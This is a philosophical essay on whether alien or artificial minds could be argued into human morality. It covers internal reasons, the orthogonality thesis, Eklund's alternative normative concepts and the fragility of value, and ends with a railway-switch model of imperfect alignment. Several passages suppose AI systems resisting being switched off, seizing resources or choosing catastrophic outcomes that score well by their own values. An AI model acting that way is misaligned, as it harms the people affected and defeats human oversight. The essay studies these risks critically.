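His main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Could he still have a reason to enlist?

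Williams starts from the premise that if something is a reason for action, people must sometimes be able to act for that reason, so it must be able to help explain what they do. An external reason can't explain Owen's enlisting by itself, because it is meant to hold whether or not he has any motive to enlist. He would also have to believe in it. But if he believed that family honour was a reason to enlist, family honour could already move him, so he would have an internal reason. Anything special about external reasons must therefore lie in how he comes to believe in them.

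A stirring speech might persuade Owen that he has a reason to enlist, but this wouldn't vindicate his family, since such speeches can persuade people of almost anything. They need him to reach that belief by thinking about the matter correctly. They are therefore claiming that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would come to want to enlist, whatever he had wanted before. Williams objects that Owen has nothing to deliberate from. If Owen could reason from his present motives to enlisting, he would have had an internal reason all along, and if he couldn't, Williams can't see how the family's claim could be true.

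Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else, often just that things would be better if the person acted differently. The argument applies to the visitors as well as to Owen. Williams thinks it can be sensible to call them cruel or selfish. But once we accept that nothing they care about would lead them to spare us, he regards the further suggestion that they are irrational as "bluff". This is the standard reading of his argument, although *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* suggests that philosophers have widely misunderstood it.

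### Reasons that don't move anyone

In "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), Korsgaard argued that Williams had assumed too much about deliberation. She accepts that reasons must be able to move people in so far as they are rational. But rage, grief or depression can stop someone from responding to a reason, so an agent who remains unmoved might still have a reason and be failing to respond to it. To tell whether this is so, we need to know what rational deliberation includes. If it includes a principle that every thinker must accept, perhaps something like Kant's moral law, the visitors could arrive at it whatever motivations they started with. Williams's point about explanation doesn't rule this out. But someone still has to produce the principle, and Korsgaard's own attempt didn't seem to apply to the paperclip maximiser.

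Realists such as Parfit go further. They say that a reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it can move the agent. Parfit thinks someone has a reason to avoid agony even if he has no desire to avoid it. In the same way, a child's pain would count against the visitors' plan even if they couldn't appreciate this, just as a colour-blind man can't see that some berries are red. Such a reason could still explain the actions of those who respond to it. On this view, Williams has shown only that external reasons don't move people who can't respond to them, and realists don't deny that.

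A colour-blind man can discover that he is missing something if he tastes the berries his friends pick out as red and finds that they are always the ripe ones. The visitors could learn to predict which acts humans call wrong, but that would only tell them something about humans. A realist can appeal to our certainty that pain matters, but, as *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* says, this strategy fails to convince anyone who doesn't share the intuition. The realist's reasons would be independent of both parties' values and binding on the visitors, but nobody seems to know how to get the visitors to agree that such reasons exist.

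Wang Huaping (2024), in *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External Reasons and Ethical Life"), defends external reasons by arguing that people can legitimately reach them not only through deliberation but also through transformation, a different psychological process. The resulting beliefs about reasons can motivate action by themselves and let a person recognise facts about value as reasons to act. For example, a man brought up to despise foreigners might live among them for a year and find he can no longer see them the same way. He may not have reached this view by reasoning from anything he used to want, yet most of us would say that he now sees them more clearly.

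This seems realistic, but a transformation can lead to any values. A paperclip maximiser might offer Ann brain surgery that would make her find paperclips precious and pity her former self for not seeing their value. To tell insight from brainwashing, we would already need a way to judge which values were better.

### Minds that no argument would move

While Williams considers what one person could conclude by deliberating, Yudkowsky claims in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that for any argument, however convincing it seems to us, at least one possible mind would not accept it.

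Yudkowsky argues partly from the number of possible minds. If we consider all minds that a trillion bits or fewer could specify, a claim about every one of them has roughly two to the trillionth power chances to be false. This is weak by itself, because a claim can cover infinitely many cases and be true of them all, as "every triangle has three sides" is. His argument from physics is better. Suppose that when a certain mind accepts an argument, one of its transistors outputs +3 volts. We could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor. At the crucial moment, a little grey man climbs out and changes the output to −3 volts. This would break no law of physics, and the argument can't prevent it. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

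He argues against the idea that every mind has a reasonable core that can inspect its own programming and overrule it. He thinks people who hope an AI will discover morality for itself often rely on this idea. But the part of an AI that inspects the program is itself part of the program. He says that removing every assumption from a mind would leave a rock, not a perfectly open-minded philosopher.

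In *Created Already in Motion*, Yudkowsky makes the point with a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but he won't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise still refuses the conclusion, so Achilles needs another premise, and then another. The tortoise already has all the premises he needs, but he lacks the disposition to draw the conclusion, and no premise can give it to him.

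Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of action, and he illustrates this with an invented word, "fuzzle". A mind may believe that pulling a toddler off a railway line is fuzzle, and that there is a toddler on the line, and still do nothing. It will act only if it is already disposed to do what it labels fuzzle. Adding the belief that it is fuzzle to do fuzzle things won't help. If we replace "fuzzle" with "right", we get a visitor who could answer questions about human ethics correctly and still attack people.

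Yudkowsky's account of how minds work supports Williams's point that new motives have to come from something already in the agent. It doesn't show that the visitor has no reason to stop, since a realist could accept the whole account and still hold that the visitor has one.

### Dissent about mathematics and science

The existence of minds that no moral argument can move does not show that there are no moral facts. The grey man could just as well make a mind reject 7 + 5 = 12, and the tortoise rejects a step of ordinary logic. Yudkowsky also gives an example from statistics. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A standard rule, due to Laplace, adds one to the number of red balls and two to the total, so the probability that the next ball is red is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7. Another mind, starting from different assumptions, could see the same five balls and conclude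 that the probability is 2/7. There may be no argument that would bring the two minds to agree, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about what is in the barrel.

That is a good reply to the simple argument, but a mind that is wrong about the barrel will tend to lose money betting on it. Suppose 80% of the balls are red, someone puts each ball back after drawing it, and both minds bet a dollar at even odds on every draw. The first bets on red and gains an average of 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60 a draw. The second keeps betting on white and loses the same amount, so after a thousand draws it will be about $600 poorer. It may never change its mind, and might reason that because betting on white has usually lost, it is bound to win next time. But if it wants money, it is doing badly by its own standards.

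The visitors lose nothing they want by being indifferent to humans. Their ships would not have reached us if they had got their physics wrong, but they did not need to care about us to make the trip. We can therefore expect minds that are good at getting what they want in a complicated world to agree a great deal about arithmetic and probability, but there is no similar pressure on them to agree about the value of human life.

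This could be because there is no moral truth to agree on, or only because there is one but nothing enforces it. The lack of a penalty can't settle which explanation is right. The number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head when he died was either even or odd, though a historian who guessed wrongly would never suffer for it. Penalties don't seem to make acts wrong, either. Suppose humans developed a weapon that worked against the visitors. The visitors would then have a selfish reason to leave people alone, but it would be strange to say that their earlier attacks had been acceptable.

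Still, success and failure give us evidence about whether our beliefs are true. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Harman described a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." To explain why she thinks this, we would naturally mention a proton. He also imagined someone who comes round a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat and thinks this is wrong. We can explain this thought by mentioning the children, the cat and the observer's upbringing. It is less clear that we also need to mention wrongness.

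Some realists answer that moral facts do explain things, as when a ruler's injustice causes a revolt. But the visitors could presumably predict the revolt just as well by studying what the subjects resented. Other realists point out that numbers don't cause vapour trails, yet most people believe in numbers. But physicists can hardly state their theories without numbers, while the visitors manage well enough without human morality. This difference doesn't disprove moral truth, but it does mean that the success of mathematics and science gives us little reason to believe in it.

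### Would general intelligence question its goals?

An AI able to overpower humanity might not resemble the visitors. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine a standard argument that AI threatens human survival. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if interpreted charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. The first requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

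A chess program that considers only legal moves is no threat to anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to ask what is relevant beyond the board and realise that it could also win by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may lose a battle to win the war. They then imagine a hugely improved Go program. People who fear such a program assume it could realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary. They see no reason why a more intelligent machine couldn't question its goals, since humans can.

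Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent AI could consider any thought a human can. But considering a claim is different from concluding that it is true, and a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the Go program would conclude that killing everyone has "negative utility" depends on what the phrase means. If it means winning fewer games, the claim is false. If it means breaking more of the Ten Commandments, or reducing the total of pleasure minus suffering, the program can recognize that the claim is true without caring.

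Häggström also describes a paperclip maximiser considering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would need a criterion for "better", and the one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it wouldn't switch. He allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximiser took up ecosystem preservation, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agreed. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

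This account explains why humans are a poor guide to the maximiser. A woman who doubts whether her career is worthwhile can judge it by her love of her family or her sense of fairness. The maximiser has only one final goal, so it has nothing else to judge that goal by. But Häggström admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent agent can have a stable goal of this kind. The assumption would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any such agent that knew them would act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. If each part had an even chance of being true and the parts were independent, which they may not be, the chance that all three are true would be one in eight.

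Even a perfectly moral machine might not spare humanity. Häggström mentions the possibility that pleasure is the only thing of value, in which case such a machine might replace human brains with something that produced more pleasure per kilogram.

Müller and Cannon say that someone could rescue the orthogonality thesis by holding that every goal is as good as any other. They add that this person could call human extinction a risk only according to their own ethics, and could not even discuss whether another view was better. Häggström, who is very sceptical about moral realism, calls this a straw man and says that he argues about ethics almost daily. His objection seems fair, since people who share enough values can show one another inconsistencies and unwelcome consequences. Such arguments would not help much with visitors who shared none of those values.

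The orthogonality thesis also implies less about actual AI than people sometimes suppose. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that intelligent agents with hostile goals are possible from the claim that they are likely, and criticizes people for moving from the first claim to the second. An argument about how minds develop could give us reason to think hostile agents are less likely, even if they remain possible.

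Heylighen (2026) makes an argument of this kind in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Living things must maintain themselves or die, and he traces their values to this need. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes will spit out a poisonous berry before it does any harm. Values also make intelligence practical, because an agent with no sense of what matters would face more possibilities than any computer could examine. Large language models absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training texts, and these values help them focus on what is relevant. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models.

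If he is right, we have reason to doubt that a system trained on human writing would end up caring only about paperclips. But learning what people value isn't the same as coming to value it, and people have written in praise of cruelty as well as kindness. The argument is even less reassuring about the visitors. They presumably evolved too, so their values and intelligence would have developed together, on a planet with no humans to care about.

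### Fighting back

Suppose the visitors attack and no argument persuades them to stop. Humans could still be right that the attack is wrong, just as someone can be right about the balls in a barrel without convincing a stubborn gambler. Persuading the visitors wouldn't prove humans right either, because persuasion can succeed without showing that a view is correct. Owen Wingrave's family might talk him into joining the army with a moving speech, and the machine that wants to preserve ecosystems gets its way with a threat and a bribe.

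People may also be entitled to resist someone who has made no mistake. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined that you are trapped at the bottom of a well when someone throws an innocent man down it. He will survive if he lands on you, but he will crush you unless you disintegrate him first with your ray gun. Many people think you may fire, although he has done nothing wrong and no reason could change his course. Similarly, a farmer can drive a wolf away from her sheep without believing that the wolf has reasoned badly. Harman could therefore consistently deny that the visitors have any reason to spare us and still expect us to fight them.

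If Ann says she is entitled to fight, though, she may mean only that her own values permit it. The visitors could accept this and say the same about themselves. They might regard the defenders of a city much as the farmer regards the wolf. Or she may mean that the visitors ought to respect her right to defend herself. That is a claim about what they have reason to do, so Williams's objection applies to it as well.

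Ann needs only the weaker claim in order to fight. Her values may also limit how she fights, for instance by requiring her to send the visitors home rather than kill them all, if she can. She would have reason to observe that limit even though the visitors observed none.

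## Two communities with different concepts of "ought"

A realist can say that Harman's visitors are missing something, as a colour-blind man cannot see that a berry is red. Matti Eklund describes a case, which he calls Alternative, where nobody seems to be missing anything. He presents it in his book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) and returns to it in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026). Normative concepts, such as "good", "right" and "ought", are the ones people use to guide and criticise conduct. In Alternative, another community has words that it uses for the same purposes as ours, but they apply to different things.

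Suppose these people live on an island and speak a language very like English. An islander who concludes that she "ought" to do something normally does it. If she doesn't, she feels guilty and her neighbours blame her. Eklund calls this pattern of use the word's normative role, and our "ought" has the same one. But the islanders' word applies to different actions, so we can write it as "ought*".

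### One rescue, two verdicts

A ferry captain has promised to deliver a violin to the next harbour by noon. On the way she sees five people stranded on the roof of a flooded house. She will break her promise if she stops to save them, and all five will drown if she doesn't.

Any realistic account of what the two words refer to would be complicated, so suppose that people ought to do whatever saves the most lives, and that they ought* to do whatever keeps the most promises. The captain can save five lives by stopping or keep one promise by sailing on, but she can't do both. She therefore ought to stop, and she ought* not to stop.

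An islander speaks truly when she says in her own language that the captain "ought" to sail on. The islanders know that the five will drown. They have learned our word and agree that the captain ought to stop, but they don't guide their lives by that word. We can also learn their word, agree that she ought* to sail on, and still want her to stop. Neither community has a false belief for the other to correct. We may find the islanders' conduct appalling, and they may feel the same about a captain who breaks her word. In *How to choose normative concepts*, Lau (2022) gives a starker example in which "right" refers to maximising overall well-being and "right*" to maximising the opposite.

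Differences between sets of rules are often harmless. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, mentions crazyhouse, a variant of chess that allows moves ordinary chess forbids. This doesn't trouble chess players, because they can choose between the games for reasons independent of either game's rules. But we use "ought" to settle such choices, and the islanders use "ought*" in the same way, so it is hard to see what we could use to choose between "ought" and "ought*".

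### A question with no neutral wording

We would like to ask which of the two concepts should guide the captain. But "should" here means "ought", so we are asking which concept people ought to use. In our example, that is the concept that would save more lives if it guided people, which is presumably "ought". The islanders will ask which concept people ought* to use, meaning the one that would lead people to keep more promises, and will presumably answer "ought*".

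These answers aren't quite automatic. Perhaps people who cared only about promises would save more lives in the long run, because they would turn up for every shift on the lifeboat. If so, it would be true that we ought to use "ought*". But we would be recommending the islanders' concept because it saved lives, so we would still be judging by our own standard.

Switching to other normative words doesn't help. If we ask which concept is better, or which one people have more reason to use, the islanders can ask which is better* and which they have more reason* to use. This is a problem for the idea of a binding standard. Suppose moral realists are right and the islanders have a reason to rescue strangers, whatever they want. They can accept this and point out that they also have a reason* to sail on.

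We could avoid favouring either side by asking a descriptive question, such as which concept is older or simpler. The two communities could agree on the answer, but it wouldn't settle what the captain should do. Lau compares this to two groups searching a bag of cubes and spheres for the objects with some unknown normative property. One group picks the cubes and the other picks the spheres. They can agree about which objects are cubes, but someone still has to explain what being a cube has to do with the normative property.

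Drake reports that Eklund calls the question we were trying to ask the "Further Question" (*Review of Matti Eklund, “Choosing Normative Concepts”*, 2020). It seems that nobody can state it without favouring one community or changing the subject. One might conclude that no such question exists, and Eklund says this may be his own view.

### Two kinds of realist

McPherson asks us to imagine an oracle who says that there are normative facts independent of anyone's mind and that nearly all our beliefs about them are true, which a moral realist might think is all she could hope for. But an oracle on the island could truthfully tell the islanders the same thing about what people ought* to do.

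Eklund therefore distinguishes two kinds of realist. A mere realist holds that some claims about what people ought to do are true independently of what anyone thinks. She can accept that some claims about what people ought* to do are true in the same way, so the islanders don't undermine her view. An ardent realist believes that "reality itself favors certain ways of valuing and acting". If she thinks it favors ours, she thinks the islanders are getting something wrong when they leave five people to drown, and not merely failing to do what our word "ought" picks out.

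Talk of what reality favours is a metaphor, and its literal meaning is hard to state. In his review of Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts*, McPherson complains that Eklund names no actual philosophers as ardent realists and gives no clear literal account of the view. He also suspects that many people who reject ardent realism will still find the symmetry between the two communities troubling. This seems right, because most people who would condemn the islanders have no theory about what reality favours, but they think they are doing more than applying one of two equally good words.

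### Moral Twin Earth

Eklund's case resembles an older one from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid people call "water" is made not of H₂O but of a different substance, XYZ. Many philosophers think that "water" refers to H₂O when we use it and to XYZ when people on Twin Earth do, because a different liquid has shaped the word's use on each planet. If so, a Twin Earth chemist who says "water is XYZ" isn't contradicting a chemist here who says "water is H₂O".

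Richard Boyd, a moral realist, offered a similar account of moral words. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains that "right" might refer to whatever natural property causally regulates people's practices of praise and blame. If that property is maximising happiness, "right" refers to maximising happiness. In the early 1990s Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with a moral version of Twin Earth, where a different property regulates the use of moral words. On Boyd's theory, an Earthling who calls an act right and a Twin Earthling who denies it are talking past each other, like the two chemists. According to Levy's *Moore on Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons find it intuitive that the two speakers disagree, and conclude that Boyd's theory must be wrong.

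According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think any version of naturalist moral realism vulnerable to this objection is hopeless. Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk the intuition behind the objection in 2013, and Horgan and Timmons defended it against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

Horgan and Timmons ask whether the two populations disagree, and use the answer to test a theory of what moral words refer to. Eklund's problem remains even if there is no disagreement. We and the islanders can agree about every claim containing "ought" and every claim containing "ought*" and still want the ferry to go in different directions. This conflict over what to do may also explain why the people on Moral Twin Earth seem to disagree with us. If it does, the intuition that they disagree with us is weaker evidence that their words mean the same as ours.

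If Horgan and Timmons are right, however, the ardent realist has some hope, because perhaps words with the same normative role can never refer to different things.

### Can the role of a word fix its reference?

On this view, the islanders as we described them are impossible. Their "ought" refers to whatever ours refers to, because it has the same role. If the captain ought to stop, an islander who says she "ought" to sail on has said something false.

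The rules for using the word "and" seem to fix its meaning. Anyone who accepts P and accepts Q may infer "P and Q", and anyone who accepts "P and Q" may infer either part. The first rule makes "P and Q" true whenever both parts are true. The second makes it false whenever either part is false, since otherwise people could infer a falsehood from a truth. Two communities that followed both rules couldn't mean different things by "and".

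It is harder to see how the role of "ought" could do the same. People tend to do what they think they "ought" to do and to blame those who don't, but this role doesn't seem to determine which actions the word refers to. Eklund adds that prominent theories of how normative words get their reference, including Boyd's, also rely on other factors.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare argued that moral judgements are prescriptions, that anyone who makes one must be willing to apply it to everyone in the same position, and that they override other considerations. He tried to derive from these features alone a version of consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. If he succeeded, islanders who used their word in this way and put promises ahead of lives would be misapplying it.

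But the more specific the role, the easier it is to imagine a community that uses a word with a slightly different role. For example, people might use a word to settle what to do and to praise each other, but never to blame anyone. Because its role differs slightly from that of "ought", the word could refer to something else and still guide the captain just as firmly. We would then want to know which role to prefer, and again we would have no neutral way to ask. Eklund calls this problem the embarrassment of riches.

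According to Drake, Eklund replies on the realist's behalf that reality may contain genuinely normative properties for only one of the competing roles. Drake objects that the ardent realist wants that role to be the one our "ought" plays, and the reply gives her no reason to think it is. Eklund himself calls the idea a "speculative metaphysical assumption".

Ruling out every rival concept still wouldn't be enough. Lau repeats Eklund's joke that being the only person to have sung a song you wrote doesn't make your singing any good. Lau also imagines a capricious god who has made it impossible for us to use any normative concepts but our own. There would then be no islanders with a different "ought", but that would be no evidence that reality favours rescuing people.

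### The Fragility Assumption

Spiller's (2026) master's thesis, *Understanding the Alternative Normative Concepts*, argues that the way Eklund sets up the problem relies on an unstated assumption about what makes one normative concept different from another, which Spiller calls the Fragility Assumption. If realists reject it, the supposed alternatives are not really alternatives. Spiller claims only that philosophers are free to reject the assumption, not that it is false, so Eklund has to argue for it before his challenge has force against realists.

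Rejecting such an assumption might help. Suppose, for example, that any concept people use the way we use "ought" is the concept of ought, however differently they apply it. The islanders would then share our concept, much as two critics can share the concept of a good film and admire different films. The islanders would disagree with us about the captain, and at most one side would be right.

A view like this removes the stipulation that both communities speak truly. But the ardent realist would still have to explain what makes the shared concept apply to stopping rather than to sailing on. If she says the concept's role determines this, she faces the objections that Hare faced, and if she says the world determines it, she has to explain how.

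### Authority without a theory of reference

McPherson, who is sympathetic to ardent realism, thinks the view doesn't depend on whether the role of "ought" fixes its reference. He imagines a connective that follows the rules for "and" until a certain date and the rules for "or" afterwards. These rules fix the connective's meaning, yet reality surely doesn't favour using it. In the same way, the role of "ought" might fix the word's reference without showing that reality favours anything.

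McPherson begins his own defence by distinguishing two kinds of standard. Those of chess, etiquette and the criminal law are what he calls generically normative, and they can conflict. If a winning move would humiliate her opponent, a player ought to make it by the standards of chess but not by those of etiquette. Other standards are authoritatively normative, which means they have a special authority over what to do. He thinks it makes no sense to suppose that two authoritative standards could require the captain to do opposite things.

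McPherson uses this to replace the metaphor with something more literal. He suggests that reality favours an action if the action has an authoritatively normative property that counts for it, no competing action has one, and the action has no such property that counts against it. He leaves open whether these properties are natural ones, such as saving lives, or something quite different.

Eklund expects an opponent to reply that the opponent's own actions have a normative* property, and to ask what is so special about being normative. McPherson answers that an authoritatively normative property is objectively special by definition. If even an all-knowing being could find nothing that favored either stopping or sailing on, neither action would have such a property. Someone who insists that the two sides are perfectly symmetrical is therefore just denying that anything has this kind of authority.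 McPherson calls that "old-fashioned nihilism", which realists already knew they had to argue against.

If this works, we can, after all, ask whether saving lives or keeping promises has authority without assuming that the answer favours us. But it doesn't help us find the answer. The islanders could adopt McPherson's definition word for word and claim that keeping promises has the authority. McPherson could fairly reply that the symmetry was never meant to be about what could persuade them. Still, an evaluator who wanted to use authority as a standard would first need some way to discover which side had it.

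In a 2017 article, the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta pressed another worry, that calling a special normative property "goodness" doesn't explain why it should have any authority over us or why anyone should pursue it. McPherson replies to a similar question from Eklund that, for a realist who takes the property to be basic, to matter is just to have that property. Explanations do have to stop somewhere, but an islander might stop hers at a different property.

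### Which concepts are privileged, and which to use

Lau thinks the Further Question conflates two questions. The theoretical question is which normative concepts, if any, are privileged. The practical question is which ones we are to use.

To answer the theoretical question, the ardent realist could try to define privilege as chemists define water. "Water is H₂O" is neither circular nor a change of subject. Chemists established it partly by passing an electric current through water, which broke down into hydrogen and oxygen. They could do this because they could already recognise water without knowing what it was made of. We have no comparable way of recognising privilege. If we look for it among the concepts we ought to use, we are relying on "ought" again, and looking among the concepts that human communities can't do without leaves us to explain why being indispensable matters.

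Suppose someone overcame this difficulty and showed that "ought" is privileged. An islander might accept the proof and still wonder whether to use privileged concepts. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane argues that no fact can settle what to do, because practical deliberation ends in something like an intention rather than a belief. Lau thinks this goes too far. If a woman craves ice cream, the fact that there is some in her fridge settles what to do, and she goes to the fridge.

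But it settles the matter because she wants ice cream. If facts can settle what to do only given someone's ends, then the fact that "ought" is privileged will settle it only for people who care about privilege or about something privilege would help them get. The ardent realist wanted privilege to matter regardless of whether people care about it. She could look for an aim that everyone has just by acting, as constitutivists do, but Lau lists six competing accounts of that aim and sees no clear link between any of them and privileged concepts.

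Lau finds no conclusive argument against ardent realism but suspects that it requires an impossible starting point, one that uses no normative concepts and from which we could convince everybody to adopt ours. A realist might give up on finding such a starting point and remain ardent. Lau thinks that if our concepts work well, nearly everyone shares them, and they have a respectable origin, it may be reasonable to believe that they are privileged even if we can't show this to someone who doesn't share them, much as people believe in tables and chairs without having refuted the sceptic.

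That seems reasonable, but the islanders could do the same. Their concepts might also work well and have an origin that is respectable by their own standards. Each community would be entitled to its confidence, but they couldn't both be right. Lau's other suggestion is to be less ardent and accept that normativity depends on a perspective.

### Does expressivism help?

Expressivists hold that someone who says the captain ought to stop is expressing an attitude, such as approval of stopping, rather than describing a fact. Philosophers usually treat expressivism as a rival to realism, but an expressivist might also want to say, as an ardent realist does, that considerations anyone could endorse favour the rescue. Some philosophers think expressivism makes this claim easier to defend, so an ardent realist might look to it for help.

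Suppose that "ought" and "ought*" both express approval. A woman who approves of stopping will say that the captain ought to stop and, if she also adopts the islanders' word, that the captain ought* to stop. Some expressivists add that calling a sentence true is just another way of asserting it, so she will call both sentences true. For her, the two words always apply to the same actions. Eklund replies that this is only because she uses both words to express the same approval. An islander who approved of sailing on could apply both words to that instead, and the argument gives no reason to side with either speaker.

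Camil Golub offered a more careful version in 2022. He argues that if the islanders' concepts don't compete with ours, we can ignore them. If they do compete, it is itself a normative question what "ought" refers to, both for them and for us. We can try to settle it by ordinary moral argument, for instance by pointing out that five people will drown. If we make a good case that our claims are true and theirs are false, we have shown that our use of the word is privileged.

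Eklund asks what would make our claims true and the islanders' false. If the answer is the way the world is, a realist could say the same without relying on expressivism. If it is the role of "ought", the embarrassment of riches returns. Golub could say instead that moral inquiry itself makes our claims true. But unless all good inquiry reaches the same conclusions, the islanders' inquiry could make their claims true as well. If it does all reach the same conclusions, that agreement needs an explanation.

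Eklund also describes a use of expressivism that gives up the hope that facts about reality privilege one concept of "ought" over the other. The captain may know that she ought to stop and that she ought* to sail on, and still seem to face the question of what to do. On a view that Eklund attributes to Clarke-Doane and Olle Risberg, she answers this question by making a decision rather than forming a belief. Eklund argued in 2020 that Clarke-Doane's pluralism about normative facts in effect raises the same challenge as Eklund's own book.

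This view explains well why we couldn't find a neutral wording for the Further Question. We were looking for a claim that would be true or false, but only a choice remained. Eklund raises the possibility that the same problem could recur with "what to do" and "what to do*". It isn't obvious what this would mean for the captain, who can only steer in one direction. But the view doesn't help an ardent realist, because an islander who decides to sail on has answered the question just as well as someone who decides to stop.

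### Reasons and shmeasons

Dasgupta has also applied the problem to artificial minds. People weigh reasons when they decide what to do, and an AI might weigh "shmeasons", which play the same part in its deliberation but favour different actions. Suppose such an AI runs the ferry. It knows there is a reason to stop and can explain this expertly to the passengers, but it also knows there is a shmeason to sail on, so it sails on. If the passengers object that it is ignoring a reason, it can reply that they are ignoring a shmeason, and both claims are true.

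Testing the AI's knowledge of ethics wouldn't reveal the difference, so an engineer would have to find out which concept guides its behaviour.

Dasgupta concludes that we must choose which standard to live by. He contrasts a parochial ethics, which is roughly for creatures like us, with a cosmopolitan ethics, which is roughly for minds of every kind. A cosmopolitan ethics looks difficult to achieve because whatever reason we gave for every mind to accept our standard, the AI could still ask for a shmeason. Under a parochial ethics, we can conclude that we ought to stop for the people on the roof without first having to satisfy the AI.

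People who already care about drowning strangers will have no difficulty choosing reasons, and the AI will have no difficulty choosing shmeasons, because each chooses by a standard it already holds rather than from outside both. The choice would be harder for a captain who had grown up partly on the island and partly among us. She might feel guilty whatever she did, and if she asked for advice, each community would recommend its own standard.

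## The paperclip maximiser and its human judges

Three people judge a paperclip maximiser's plan for ten thousand tonnes of steel and quickly agree that the maximiser is misaligned. But one of them wants the steel for a bridge, another for a hospital and the third for a statue of his late wife. Each thinks the other two would waste it, so the maximiser might ask why they call only its values misaligned.

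The obvious answer is that the three people are far more like one another than any of them is like the maximiser. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a line of thought that threatens this answer because, taken to its conclusion, it implies that nearly everyone is a paperclip maximiser from someone else's standpoint.

### Why a small difference might matter

The argument begins with the claim that value is fragile, meaning that if a very powerful agent reshapes the world to suit values slightly different from ours, the result will contain almost nothing we care about. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% like your friend. Yudkowsky, who popularised the claim, imagines a machine with all our values but one. If it lacked our dislike of boredom,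 people might replay a single perfect experience for eternity. They might spend eternity inside pleasant illusions if the missing value were our wish for contact with reality.

The AI researcher Katja Grace objects that these small differences are unusual, because each removes something completely. A face without a nose looks very wrong, but programs trained to draw faces hardly ever leave out the nose.

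Carlsmith knows of one more general argument, a version of Goodhart's law, on which a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once they aim at the measure itself. Schools that raise exam marks have usually taught their pupils more. But an agent that searched every possible arrangement of matter for the one with the highest marks might replace the pupils with machines that print correct answers. Marks and learning rise together over the ordinary range of options but not over this larger one, where the winning arrangement is no better for education than one picked at random. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight, since someone still has to explain when and why higher marks stop going with more learning.

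Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) partly answer this question in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The agent agrees with the humans about three of the four possible settings.

| Setting | Value to the humans | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
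| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's favourite setting is the crash. With ten switches there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, and an agent could agree with the humans about 1,023 of them and still choose a disaster. Cross and colleagues prove that if the humans rate no setting as perfect, any test that tolerates even one disagreement can let through such an agent. The test can safely tolerate more disagreements if the humans rate more settings as perfect. If they rated 100 of the 1,024 as perfect, the agent would have to disagree with them about all 100 and also give top marks to a terrible one.

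How hard the agent optimises matters too. In one of the models that Cross and colleagues describe, the probability of each setting is proportional to

p(x) × e^(k × g(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of setting x before the agent acts, g(x) is its value to the agent, and k is the agent's power. If the four settings start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% when k is 0, 31% when k is 1, 70% when k is 10 and over 99.99% when k is 100. This is why Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation, such as an agent that picks from among its better options instead of always taking the best. With 1,024 settings and one misjudged crash, an agent that chose at random from its top 102 would crash less than 1% of the time.

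These results show that catastrophic agents can pass the test, not that they are likely to. They also depend on counting how often the agent disagrees with the humans, not by how much. The railway agent disagrees only once, but it gives a perfect score to a crash. Suppose its scores were always within 0.05 of the humans' scores. It would then give the crash at most 0.05 and going straight on at least 0.85, so the trains would be safe. In general, if an agent's scores are always within ε of ours, its choice can be at most 2ε worse than ours by our scores, because it can overrate its own choice by ε and underrate ours by ε. So for value to be fragile, the difference between the agent's scores and ours has to be small in familiar cases and large in some case the agent will eventually consider.

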